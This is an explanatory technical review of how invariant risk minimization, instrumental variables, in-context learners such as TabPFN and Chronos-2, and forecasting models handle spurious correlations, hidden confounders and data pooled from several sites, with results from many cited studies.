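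Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on images of handwritten digits. The label showed whether the digit was below five, but was wrong for a random 25% of the images. They coloured the images so that colour disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in one training group, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test group. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training groups and 17.1% on the test group, while invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% on the training groups and 66.9% on the test group. A model given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test group, and the best possible score without colour was 75%. Ignoring colour lowers training accuracy, just as leaving out X₂ doubles the first site's error.

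### When comparing groups fails

The colour example had one varying feature and two groups. Each group adds one condition on the predictor, and each varying feature adds a weight that these conditions have to rule out. If the sites had a second questionnaire, there would be three weights, and two conditions could not determine them all. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved for a linear classification model that invariant risk minimization recovers the stable features if there are more groups than varying features. Otherwise it relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the stable one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more varying features than groups.

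Nonlinear predictors pose a further problem because the penalty depends only on their behaviour on the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed one that nearly matches the optimal invariant predictor on the training groups but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different groups. Its accuracy is almost zero when the varying correlations are reversed. It also nearly minimises the training objective, so a low value of that objective does not rule out such a predictor.

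The practical penalty is also weaker than the principle behind it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the penalty can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalize worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

Sometimes the groups don't differ in the way needed to reveal which relation is stable. If both sites had v = 1, weights of (0.5, 0.5) would be best at both, and nothing in the records would distinguish the rating from a cause. Invariant causal prediction would identify no causes. Invariant risk minimization would choose these weights because they have the lowest error, and would fail at the third site. Randomly splitting one hospital's records into two groups has the same result.

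The outcome's mechanism may also differ between groups. If a new treatment at the second site halved the effect of health on recovery, the slope on X₁ would be 1 at one site and 0.5 at the other. All four sets of features would fail the test. An analyst using invariant causal prediction can see this failure, but invariant risk minimization still returns a predictor. A change in the amount of noise in Y is less serious. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₁ because the residual variances differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization to allow for such a change.

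These weaknesses also show up in practice. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) reports that no method for generalizing to new groups had convincingly beaten ordinary pooled training across standard benchmarks.

### Using the context to identify the group

Both methods ignore X₂ because they choose one rule for all sites, but an in-context learner can use a different rule at each site. The variance of X₂ is 2 + v, which is 3 at the first site and 6 at the second, so the learner can tell which weights to use even from a context without recoveries. At the third site, the negative correlation between X₁ and X₂ shows that the scale is reversed. A learner pretrained on such sites could use weights of (0.5, −0.5) and get an error of 0.5 there as well, half that of the invariant rule.

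Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to adapt in this way. Each training sequence contained images from a single group, and the network predicted each label from the image and the unlabelled images before it. They proved that the ideal version of this method matches the best predictor for a training group when it has a long enough context from that group, and matches ordinary pooled training when it has no context.

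Context can also help a learner find a stable coefficient. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the outcome depends on a patient's x₁ and on the group's average of x₂, but not on the patient's own x₂. A regression on x₁ and x₂ gives x₂ some weight because x₂ carries some information about the group average. If the two features are correlated, this also makes the coefficient on x₁ wrong. Adding the group average as an input corrects both coefficients. The derivation takes the group averages as given, so it does not show that a network learns to compute them.

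Their experiments give mixed support. On handwritten characters grouped by writer, accuracy for new writers rose from 78.7% without context to 87.2% with 25 images by the same writer. Pooled training scored 79.3%. When the training sequences mixed images by different writers, accuracy with 25 images was only 81.1%, so the grouping mattered. On tumour images from several hospitals, the method scored 92.0% without context and 90.8% with 100 images. Pooled training scored 68.6%. The gain over pooled training cannot come from adapting to the new hospital, because it was already present without context. Training on mixed sequences also did equally well.

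Adapting to one site is a different goal from finding a relation that is stable across sites. A learner that adapts to the first site's records arrives at weights of (0.5, 0.5), which are right for that site's next patient but not for a patient from the third site. Gupta and colleagues warn that in-context learners may "zoom in" on spurious correlations that predict well in certain groups. Adapting is the better strategy when the context and the query come from the same site, but when they come from different sites, the learner needs a relation that holds at both.

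Vlontzos and colleagues point out that an invariance method for an in-context learner has to act on the context, by choosing or editing the examples. Invariant risk minimization changes a model's weights, so a user who wants the stable relation cannot simply apply it.

### Instrumental variables

Comparing groups does not solve the problem of a hidden cause that acts in the same way in every group. This problem can be solved with an instrumental variable, which changes the feature, is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the feature.

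Suppose sicker patients receive larger doses of a drug. Let u be severity, which nobody recorded, and let z be the prescribing habit of the doctor on duty, with

dose x = z + u and recovery y = x − u + noise.

Each extra unit of the drug improves recovery by one. But if doctors' habits (z) and severity (u) are independent and each has a variance of one, regressing recovery (y) on dose (x) gives a slope of 0.5, because patients on high doses tend to be sicker. If patients arrive at random, doctors' habits are unrelated to severity, so z can serve as an instrument.

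Two-stage least squares first regresses the dose on the instrument, which gives the part of each dose that the doctor's habit accounts for. It then regresses recovery on this predicted dose. In matrix form, with rows for patients,

Θ̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX, then X̂ = ZΘ̂, then β̂ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀY.

In the example, the predicted dose is z, and recovery equals z plus noise, so the second stage gives the correct slope of 1. The method needs at least as many instruments as features, and it becomes unreliable when the instruments barely affect the features. A hospital label would be a valid instrument only if hospitals differed in how much they prescribe but not in how sick their patients are.

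Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer can carry out this procedure in context. "Endogeneity" is the econometric term for a correlation between a feature and the unexplained part of the outcome. They rewrote the two stages as one iterative calculation that improves Θ and β together at each step, then specified attention weights that make a two-layer block perform one step. A looped transformer passes its input through this same block repeatedly. Its distance from the two-stage estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, so each additional digit of accuracy takes about the same number of extra loops.

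They also trained such a network, with ten passes through a two-layer block, for 300,000 steps on simulated tasks. Each context had up to 50 examples, each with five features and ten instruments. The trained network came close to two-stage least squares in both its predictions and its implied coefficients. They measured these coefficients by changing one feature of the query at a time. The network and two-stage least squares both did better than ordinary least squares.

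The network beat two-stage least squares in harder cases, when the instruments were weak, when they had a quadratic effect on the features, and when there were only three instruments for five features. In the last case, the data do not determine the coefficients. The network probably did better because the coefficients in all the training tasks came from one normal distribution, so it could learn which values were likely. This advantage may disappear on tasks whose coefficients follow a different distribution.

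### What a transformer can represent and what pretraining teaches it

Liang and colleagues used weights they constructed by hand to prove that the architecture is not an obstacle, but training need not lead to those weights. In their experiment, training did produce a network that behaved similarly, because the pretraining data had an unusual hidden confounder that affected the context examples but not the query.

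In the dose example, a predictor that sees only the dose minimises its error with a coefficient of 0.5 if severity influenced the query patient's dose as it did in the context, and with a coefficient of 1 if severity did not influence it. Liang and colleagues trained on queries of the second kind, so training rewarded the causal answer. Ordinary pretraining draws the context and the query from the same process, so it rewards the association. Their results therefore do not show that a language model or a tabular model like TabPFN corrects for hidden confounders.

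Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, studied pretraining data in which a hidden confounder ε is present throughout. It enters each feature, multiplied by a strength rⱼ, and also enters the outcome. For a one-layer transformer with simplified linear attention, they proved that pretraining moves the weights away from an unbiased reference by an amount proportional to rⱼ. This shift biases the predictions. Unlike the bias of least squares, the prediction bias can cancel out when the strengths of different features sum to zero.

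"Bias" here means how far a network's prediction is from the one that the true causal coefficients would give. A biased network can still be more accurate than an unbiased one if its queries contain the same confounder. The unbiased reference is a benchmark whose weights include the true coefficients of the task at hand, so a network could not learn it as a rule. The theorem therefore doesn't show that pretraining missed a better general method.

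Wang and colleagues propose a way to correct an already biased model without changing its weights. The user collects examples without confounding, for instance from a randomised experiment, and runs the model on them twice, first with the true outcomes and then with the first run's errors as the outcomes. The second run's prediction is used to correct the first. In *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, this reduced the error of a five-layer nonlinear transformer from 0.28 to 0.12 under the weakest confounding tested and from 0.60 to 0.26 under the strongest.

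The number of examples needed varies. The five-layer test used 0.16% as many unconfounded examples as pretraining examples. In the linear experiments, which used ten million pretraining examples, that share would be 16,000. On restaurant reviews, a Llama language model predicted popularity on a scale of roughly 0 to 100 with an average error of 23.8. The correction lowered the error to 22.8 with 15 examples and to 16.7 with 60, though part of the gain may come from the additional examples rather than the second run.

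*OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026) also builds instruments into the network, using a sequence model's earlier internal states as instruments for later ones and training the two stages separately. On synthetic data, this reduced the bias in the estimated effect but increased the prediction error. Training both stages together lowered the prediction error but spoiled the causal estimate, so a developer who selected models by prediction error would have chosen the one with the worse causal estimate.

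## What do in-context learners do with tables pooled from several sites?

Vlontzos and colleagues, who devised the example of the hospital with the misleading machine, also simulated such hospitals. They measured how far two in-context learners, ridge regression fitted to the context and TabPFN, rely on the equipment offset. They also tested whether choosing different context rows reduces this reliance, since users of a pretrained model normally change only its context.

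### The simulated hospitals

Each table has ten columns: three for health, C, three for the offset, S, and four of pure noise. The equations extend the simplified ones used so far:

S = aU + √(1 − a²) × noise + m and Y = average of C + bU + noise.

The factor √(1 − a²) keeps the variance of S at one within a site. The table contains αS rather than S, so α sets the scale of the offset relative to health. The calibration m varies between sites with a standard deviation of 1.5, while a and b are the same at every site. The three training sites and two test sites have 300 patients each.

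The Causal Sensitivity Ratio measures reliance by experiment. For a patient from a test site, the experimenter replaces only S with the value from a patient at another site and records how much the prediction changes, then does the same with C. The ratio is the average change from swapping S divided by the average change from swapping C. Despite the name, a low value is good, and zero means that the learner ignores the offset.

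The ratio works only if C and S are in separate columns. If a single column contains C + αS, both swaps act through the same weight, so that weight cancels in the ratio. Vlontzos and colleagues motivate their work with measurements that blend the two signals, but their results apply to tables with separate causal and spurious columns.

### Why ridge regression relies on the offset

For the derivation, let there be one column of each kind, both with a variance of one within the site. Write ρ_C and ρ_S for the covariances of C and S with recovery. The second comes entirely from demographics and equals ab. C and S are uncorrelated, so ridge regression gives each column the weight it would get alone, which is its covariance with recovery divided by the sum of its variance and the penalty λ:

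w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ) and w_S = αρ_S / (α² + λ).

Swapping C moves the prediction by w_C times the difference between the two patients, and swapping S moves it by αw_S times their difference. Dividing the averages gives

ratio = [α²(1 + λ) / (α² + λ)] × (ρ_S / ρ_C) × κ,

where κ is the average size of a difference in S relative to a difference in C. If both patients' sites had the same calibration, κ would be 1. The study shifts the calibration by 1.5, which makes κ about 1.52. When α is 1, the first factor is also 1, whatever the penalty. In the running example, ρ_C is 1 and ρ_S is 0.36, so the ratio is about 0.55.

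The number of context rows does not appear in the formula. As rows accumulate, the estimated weights converge to w_C and w_S, so the ratio converges to a positive number. A heavier penalty shrinks w_S but never makes it zero. Vlontzos and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which they limit to ridge regression in a footnote. The cause is more general, because any learner that minimises its error within one hospital will use S as a stand-in for the missing demographics. They acknowledge in the footnote that a nonlinear learner might avoid the result if it modelled the differences between sites.

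Vlontzos and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as failure. But because of κ, a learner that weights S and C equally already has a ratio of 1.52. The ratio passes 1 once the weight on S exceeds about two-thirds of the weight on C.

### What the two learners did

The study tested 64 settings, combining four values each of ρ_S, ρ_C and α. At α = 1, the measured ratio correlated closely with ρ_S/ρ_C, at 0.997 for the linear learner and 0.979 for TabPFN. TabPFN's ratio rises and falls with the formula, but its value can be quite different. In the most misleading combination, ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, the formula gives 3.54, while the measured ratio was 3.56 for the linear learner and 5.78 for TabPFN.

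The formula does not explain the effect of α. With the study's penalty of 0.001, it predicts that the ratio grows by about 10% as α rises from 0.1 to 2, because a regression with almost no penalty compensates for the scale of a column. The linear learner's average ratio instead rose from 0.42 to 1.97. Vlontzos and colleagues count this as confirmation because the formula predicts some increase, but they do not explain why the increase was so much larger than predicted.

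More context raised the ratio when the spurious signal was strong and lowered it when the signal was weak. With ρ_S = 0.7 and ρ_C = 0.3, increasing the context from 16 rows to 512 raised the linear learner's ratio from 2.00 to 3.48 and TabPFN's from 3.14 to 4.95. With the two values reversed, the linear learner's ratio fell from 1.09 to 0.79 and TabPFN's from 0.86 to 0.60. A likely reason is that 16 rows are very few for ten columns, so the weights are mostly noise. Two equally noisy weights would give a ratio near κ, or 1.52. More rows remove the noise, and the ratio moves towards its long-run value, which can be above or below κ.

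TabPFN had a higher ratio than the linear learner in only 15 of the 64 settings, mainly those with a strong spurious signal and a high α. The median difference was 0.147, with TabPFN lower. The study's claim that more expressive models are more vulnerable therefore holds only in those 15 settings.

A higher ratio does not always mean a larger error either. In the most misleading combination at α = 1, TabPFN had a higher ratio than the linear learner but a lower root mean squared error at unseen sites (3.49 versus 5.15). In another test, Vlontzos and colleagues increased S's overlap with C. The average ratio rose from 1.74 to 3.21, while the error at unseen sites rose only from 2.92 to 2.98.

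### Editing the context

The first remedy, environment stratification, takes the same number of context rows from each training site. The second, S-swap, adds a copy of every context row in which S comes from a patient at another site, while C and recovery stay the same. Pairs of rows with different offsets and the same recovery are evidence that the offset does not matter. These are the results for the most misleading combination at α = 1, with errors at unseen sites:

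| Context | Linear: ratio | Linear: error | TabPFN: ratio | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 |
| Even sampling | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 |
| Swapped copies | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 |

With swapped copies, the offset had almost no effect on TabPFN's predictions. Its average response to a change in S fell from 1.891 to 0.053, while its response to a change in C rose from 0.144 to 1.347, so it had not become unresponsive in general. Yet its error at unseen sites rose slightly. Sampling evenly gave TabPFN a lower error than swapping did in all five settings that Vlontzos and colleagues report. They also added copies that contained only C and recovery, which cut the linear learner's error by 26% but raised its ratio by 12%.

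Even sampling probably helps because it draws on several sites at all. The study describes the standard context in this comparison as 64 rows drawn at random from all three training sites. That already gives about 21 rows from each, so making the numbers equal should change little. The standard ratios also match the main experiment's to three decimals, although the study describes that experiment's contexts as coming from a single site.

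A single-site baseline would explain the results. Pooling three sites raises the variance of S from 1 to about 2.5 on average, which divides the weight on S by 2.5 and lowers the predicted ratio from 3.54 to 1.41, close to the reported 1.27. The study's explanation is that mixing sites weakens the correlation between S and recovery in the context, but that correlation fell only from 0.299 to 0.286.

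Swapping also requires the user to know which columns to swap. According to the abstract, the remedies need no knowledge of which part of the data is causal, but the practical advice is to estimate the spurious columns first, for instance by finding those whose averages differ strongly between sites. In the simulations, health had the same distribution at every site, so a user following this rule could not mistake it for an offset. Average health does differ between real hospitals, so the same user might swap a true cause there and make the learner ignore it.

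### The test on pancreas cells

For a test on real measurements, Vlontzos and colleagues used 16,382 human pancreas cells. Five sequencing technologies had produced the data, and each served as a site. The outcome was the activity of the insulin gene. They compressed the gene measurements into principal components, which are weighted combinations of genes, and treated five components as spurious because these varied more between technologies than between cell types. They then changed the outcome to create strong confounding:

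Y = insulin activity + 0.5 × P + noise,

where P is the component most strongly tied to the technology. Swapping reduced the ratio from 3.42 to 0.38, but the error on unseen technologies rose from 1.74 to 9.12. Even sampling left the ratio at 3.40 and lowered the error to 1.64.

Vlontzos and colleagues attribute the larger error to the swapped rows, which don't resemble the output of any real technology. The equation suggests another reason, which is that P is used to compute the outcome of every cell. P is therefore a cause of this artificial outcome, whereas a confounder would affect P and the outcome separately, so a learner that ignores P should do worse. The experiment is good evidence that swapping suppresses reliance on chosen columns in real measurements, but it does not test whether swapping protects against real confounding.

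### What site labels can reveal

In the simulated hospitals, a and b are the same everywhere, so a one-unit increase in S is associated with the same increase in recovery at every site. Vlontzos and colleagues' model keeps this correlation at a new hospital and changes only the level of S, although they write that the correlation breaks down there. Comparing slopes across sites would therefore not reveal a problem. The only evidence of one is in the site averages of S and recovery, which invariant prediction can use.

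With three sites, this clue consists of three pairs of averages. In the running example, with 100 patients per site, recovery noise of variance one, and a correction for health, the slope between the averages typically has a standard error of about 0.055 if the sites differ only in calibration. A learner could then easily distinguish the true slope of zero from the 0.36 within each site. If average recovery also varies between hospitals for other reasons, such as staffing, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error rises to about 0.24, and three sites are no longer enough to distinguish the two slopes reliably.

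Site labels also offer an alternative to ignoring S. As with fixed effects, the learner can subtract each site's average from S, which requires only unlabelled records from the new hospital. The following table gives the expected squared error for a patient at a new hospital in the same example, with calibration varying as much as in the simulations:

| Treatment of S | Weight on S | Squared error |
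|---|---|---|
| Weight learned at one other hospital | 0.36 | 1.81 |
| S ignored | 0 | 1.36 |
| Weight learned from many pooled hospitals | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| Site average subtracted from S | 0.36 | 1.23 |

The most accurate rule keeps the full weight on S, although the Causal Sensitivity Ratio would rank it below the rule that ignores S. The third row may also help explain why TabPFN had lower errors with even sampling than with swapping, since even sampling reduces the weight on S without removing it.

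However, a learner cannot tell from the labels whether the relation will hold at a new hospital, because all three training hospitals use the same assignment rule. If the new hospital assigned patients to wards at random, S would carry no information about recovery there, and subtracting the site average would give an error of 1.49, compared with 1.36 for ignoring S.

The study does not test whether TabPFN can use site labels, because its tables had no site column. The version tested is unlikely to have learned to use them, because the pretraining tables Zhang and colleagues describe had no groups.

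### Real tables with groups

The usual way of testing, which draws test rows from the same groups as the training rows, can easily hide the problem. *Beyond IID* includes a real dataset on which almost every model had zero error when tested this way. The task was much harder when the test rows came from new groups, and the ranking of the models changed.

On datasets with grouped splits, the best tabular foundation model ranked 5.9 places worse out of 28 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.7), after controlling for size and other properties. But only 18 of the benchmark's datasets have such splits, and only 5.1% of the comparisons between pairs of methods on them were statistically significant.

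Keeping the group column may help because it shows which context rows belong together, even when the name of an unseen hospital means nothing by itself. By default, the benchmark deletes the column from datasets in which every row has its own label, so that models do not overfit to it. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when the benchmark left the group columns unchanged. Prior Labs kept the column when testing TabPFN-3.5 on such datasets, so part of that model's improvement on grouped data may come from the column rather than from its new pretraining.

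A column identifying the group is most useful when the query comes from a known group. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), TabPFN predicted which yogurt a consumer would choose. One version without information about who was choosing was right 46% of the time. The strongest conventional model, which allowed for differences between consumers, was right about 75% of the time, and the best version of TabPFN that distinguished consumers beat it by 3.6%. TabPFN was adapting to known consumers here, so the result does not show how well it would predict the choices of new ones.

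Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on new populations in three datasets. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All nine did worse on the new populations, by 0.003 to 0.060. The drop was smallest when the models predicted voter turnout in the southern United States from other regions, and largest when they predicted lead levels in children's blood across levels of household poverty. Models that did better on familiar populations also tended to do better on new ones. Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real tables does not make a model more robust, but they count TabPFN-3, which was trained only on synthetic data, among the models trained on real tables.

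An average can also hide large differences within each group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports TabPFN's accuracy in three US states. Within a state, accuracy averaged 79.6% overall and 66.8% for the worst subpopulation. When the context came from a different state, these figures fell to 78.2% and 64.2%. Both drops were far smaller than the gap between overall and worst-subpopulation accuracy within a state. The best variant of a light retraining method raised worst-subpopulation accuracy across states to 76.9%.

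### A planted correlate

A drop in accuracy does not reveal whether a model relied on a spurious correlate. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this directly by adding an artificial column to four datasets. In the training data, which TabPFN receives as context, the column averaged 1 for cases with label one and 0 for cases with label zero. In the test data, it averaged −1 for cases with label one. The table gives accuracy after this reversal:

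| Model | Heart | Bank | Adult | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

TabPFN may be less robust to spurious correlations than Liu and colleagues conclude. They treat its result on the Law data as an anomaly caused by extreme imbalance. But the reversal changes the planted column only for cases with label one, so accuracy falls little if such cases are rare. In the usual coding of Adult, a census dataset, about a quarter of people have label one. A model that misclassified all of them and no one else would still score about 0.75, which is TabPFN's result. In Law, a dataset of law students, label one is probably the more common label, so the reversal would affect most cases.

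Heart and Bank are better evidence of robustness, but TabPFN reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on them without the planted column, so the column could add little. This fits the ridge formula, in which reliance depends on how strong the spurious signal is relative to the causal one.

### Tables with a time order

In some applications, the test rows are later than all the training rows. *Beyond IID* found that such temporal splits had no significant effect on the rank of the best foundation model after controlling for dataset size. The control matters because these models do badly on very large tables, and 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows.

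That result concerns how the models rank, so the relation between features and outcome may still change over time and hurt all of them. *TabDivER* (2026) describes this problem in systems that fill the context with past rows similar to the query, because those rows can have outdated labels. On six industrial datasets with temporal splits, choosing more varied rows raised TabPFN-v2's average accuracy only from 0.844 to 0.850.

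Pretraining on changing relations has not solved the problem either. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic tables from causal models that evolve over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested it on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift, most of them unlike gradual drift. On average, the new pretraining made performance under shift 1.4 percentage points worse, and every shift that had been harmful was still harmful.

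Nguyen and colleagues instead propose an alarm that briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on labelled cases from the old setting. These two aims conflict less on a harmfully shifted batch than on familiar data, so the error on the labelled cases ends up lower, which triggers the alarm. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, but in experiments the alarm matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

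The alarm needs no labels from the new setting, which makes it practical but also limits what it can detect. Suppose a new hospital's ward rule removes the link between the offset and recovery. In the simplified model, the distribution of C and S can stay exactly the same, and then no method that uses only the features can detect the change.

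## How do forecasting models use a group of related series?

Differencing requires time order and fixed effects require group labels, and tabular models often have neither. A time series foundation model such as Chronos-2 receives both, because it takes whole series as input and the user specifies which ones belong together. In experiments, current forecasters ignore a single unrelated series fairly well, but many also fail to use series that would help, and some become less accurate when a group contains many unrelated series or copies of the same one.

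### Group attention

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that shares information across related series. The model first rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of its own history and dampens extreme values. A random walk still wanders after this step, so the preprocessing does not remove the cause of spurious regression. The model then cuts each series into patches (short stretches of consecutive values) and turns each patch into a vector. The input also contains patches for the forecast period. These hold values only for covariates whose future the user already knows, such as planned promotions, and a mask marks the unknown values.

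Two types of attention layer alternate. Time attention works along one series and lets each patch draw on the other patches of that series. Group attention works across series at one point in time. In simplified form, it replaces the information vᵢ in the current patch of series i with

Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where the weights aᵢⱼ are positive, add up to one, and depend on the content of the patches.

The user gives every series a group identifier, and the model turns these identifiers into a second mask. With identifiers (1, 1, 1, 2, 2), the mask sets aᵢⱼ to zero whenever series i and j have different identifiers, so the model shares information among the first three series and between the last two. If all five identifiers were different, the model would forecast each series alone. Group attention has no position information because the series in a group have no natural order.

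A group may be a single series, several series with a shared source, several quantities from one system, or a target with its covariates. The group identifiers only allow the model to share information between series. The model must infer from the histories which series are useful and how they are related.

A group attention layer never directly connects March in one series with June in another, so the model needs both time attention and group attention to use an earlier value of a covariate. For example, time attention can carry the value forward within the covariate, and group attention can then pass it to the target.

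### Learning relations from synthetic groups

Large collections of real related series are scarce, so the developers generated their own. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Chronos-2*, an extended version of the first report. A generator draws separate series with trends, seasons or random fluctuations and then couples them. Instantaneous coupling mixes the values at each time step, using a random matrix or a small random neural network. Sequential coupling makes later values of one series depend on earlier values of others, through a random causal graph or a random recurrent network. The training data also include real series, but only as single series.

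Suppose a matrix turns two separate series F and G into x = F + 0.5G and y = F − 0.5G. Neither x nor y affects the other, but training rewards the model for using x to predict y because both contain F. Like TabPFN, Chronos-2 therefore learns to predict from associations, whether or not they are causal.

Turning on group attention raised Chronos-2's skill score by 4.1 percentage points on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, 68 of which involve related series or covariates. The skill score is the average reduction in error relative to a forecast that repeats the last season. This average does not show which relations the model used, so other researchers have tested forecasters on synthetic series with known relations.

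### One hidden state and many noisy channels

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, tested five forecasters without changing their weights: Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t₀ and CITRAS-FM. In one test, a hidden state z plays the role of the common component:

zₜ = 0.95zₜ₋₁ + noise, Yₜ = zₜ + noise, Xⱼₜ = 0.75zₜ + noise.

The models had to forecast Y eight steps ahead from 512 steps of history. They also received the history of one noisy channel X, to which Choi and colleagues added 15 more channels of one of three kinds. Independent channels measure z with noise of their own and so add information. Copies repeat the first channel exactly, and irrelevant channels have nothing to do with z. The table gives the mean absolute error over 256 test windows for each of five random seeds:

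| Forecaster | One channel | 15 independent added | 15 copies added | 15 irrelevant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.7786 | 0.7725 | 0.7865 | 0.7896 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.7791 | 0.7587 | 0.7813 | 0.7792 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.7845 | 0.7819 | 0.7837 | 0.7923 |
| t₀ | 0.7859 | 0.7785 | 0.7860 | 0.7907 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.7871 | 0.7827 | 0.7830 | 0.7881 |
| Fitted state-space model | 0.7621 | 0.7404 | 0.7621 | 0.7642 |
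| Ideal forecaster | 0.7599 | 0.7359 | 0.7599 | 0.7599 |

The ideal forecaster is given the equations, but the state-space model (a standard statistical model of a hidden state that changes over time) has to estimate their coefficients from the same 512 steps.

The differences are small because most of the target's movement is unpredictable. Even the ideal forecaster gains only 0.024 from 15 more independent channels. TimesFM-3 achieved 85% of that gain and Chronos-2 only 25%. Chronos-2 did better with four independent channels than with 16 in all five seeds.

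The irrelevant channels raised Chronos-2's error by 0.011, which cancelled almost two-thirds of the benefit of the informative channel. Its error with no extra channels was 0.7957. For TiRex-2, the irrelevant channels cancelled nearly all of the benefit. TimesFM-3 was hardly affected, so a pretrained forecaster can avoid this harm.

These irrelevant channels are a mild form of spurious correlate because they are as persistent as z, and persistent series tend to correlate by chance. Over 512 steps, a typical irrelevant channel would have a correlation of about 0.16 with the target, positive or negative, and the strongest of 15 would reach about 0.3, compared with 0.61 for the informative channel.

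The state-space model lost only 0.002 to the irrelevant channels, although it had no information about which ones were irrelevant. But its equations had the right form from the start. Choi and colleagues also fitted SparseDirect, a linear regression that keeps only a few predictors and does not assume a hidden state. It lost 0.021, more than any of the pretrained models, so the problem is not specific to them.

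Chronos-2's error rose steadily with the number of copies, even though copies add no information. This is possibly because it treats them as separate evidence, much as some tabular models do with repeated measurements. If a forecaster estimates z at a single moment, with no history, its best estimate from one channel has an error variance of 0.44. If it mistook 16 copies of that channel for independent channels, it would give their shared noise too much weight, and its error variance would be 0.71.

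In the study, a simple linear readout recovered z from Chronos-2's internal values about equally well with and without copies, even though the forecasts were worse with copies, which also fits this explanation. CITRAS-FM's error fell as copies were added, perhaps because it gives a single channel too little weight. Copies did not harm the state-space model's forecasts because the program deletes exact duplicates before fitting. Choi and colleagues did not test that model with near-duplicates, such as readings from two thermometers in the same room.

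### Signals that arrive early

In the hidden-state test, the useful information is in the recent values of each channel. A second test by Choi and colleagues requires a forecaster to look further back. The covariate X is pure noise, and the target repeats it after a delay of L steps:

Yₜ = 0.8Xₜ₋L + 0.6 × noise.

With a delay of 8 or 16 steps and a forecast of 8 steps, the history of X contains every value of X that the forecast needs. Without the covariate, the models had errors of about 0.80, and the best possible error is 0.48. Chronos-2 reached 0.54 at a delay of 8 and 0.61 at a delay of 16, achieving 82% and 59% of the possible improvement. The other four models, including TimesFM-3, which handled the irrelevant channels best, achieved less than 2% of it. SparseDirect reached 0.49 at both delays, so the context contained enough information to learn the relation.

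How the user supplies the covariate also matters. When Choi and colleagues added its future values, TiRex-2's error at a delay of 8 fell from 0.80 to 0.67, even though those values contain no information about the target in the forecast period. TiRex-2 processes covariates with a known future differently, including a pass backwards in time, which may help it use the history. But the forecasts also began to depend on the irrelevant values. When Choi and colleagues replaced the covariate's future with new random numbers, Chronos-2's forecasts changed by 0.16 on average, compared with only 0.015 when the covariate had no relation to the target at all. A covariate that is useful at one delay can therefore distort the model's forecasts at another.

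*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete failure. It tests forecasters with "unit tests", a software term for small checks with a known correct answer. In one group of tests, the covariate is an exact copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead, and the task is to forecast 48 steps. Copying the last 48 values of the covariate would therefore give a perfect forecast. When the target was a random walk, Chronos-2's error without the covariate was 1.02 times that of a forecast that repeats the target's last value. With the covariate, it was 0.98 times. When the target was normally distributed noise, the covariate made almost no difference.

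The longer delay probably explains part of the contrast with Choi and colleagues' results. In another of their tests, a brief event in the covariate causes a response in the target. Chronos-2 forecast a response with 47% of the correct strength when there was no delay, 34% when the delay was 16 steps and 0.2% when it was 64 steps. A regression fitted to the same context stayed between 67% and 71%. At 64 steps, information about the event still reached the target's part of the network, even though it hardly changed the forecast. A simple classifier using the values that Chronos-2 computes for the target could distinguish the event from a mirror-image decoy with a probability of 0.93.

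Delay is only part of the explanation. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also gave Chronos-2 NVIDIA's share price and a covariate that contained the price 16 days ahead. The covariate reduced Chronos-2's scaled error only from 10.56 to 9.90. It reduced the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on the same data, from 11.29 to 4.29. Share prices move much like a random walk, so the last price is already a fairly good forecast, and Chronos-2 may rely on it too heavily.

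The practical difference was smaller in a test on the Delaware River, where an upstream gauge shows changes in flow about 14 hours early. Adding the gauge's data reduced Chronos-2's error from 7.16 to 6.74 and DLinear's from 8.82 to 6.69. DLinear used the signal much better, but the final forecasts were almost equally accurate.

More training can partly correct the failure. After Ghoroghchian and colleagues retrained Chronos-2 on series with leading indicators, its relative error on random walks fell from 1.02 to 0.77. Retraining it on all their tests together helped little. They suspect the architecture is limiting, but other training settings might have worked better.

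### An unrelated random walk as a covariate

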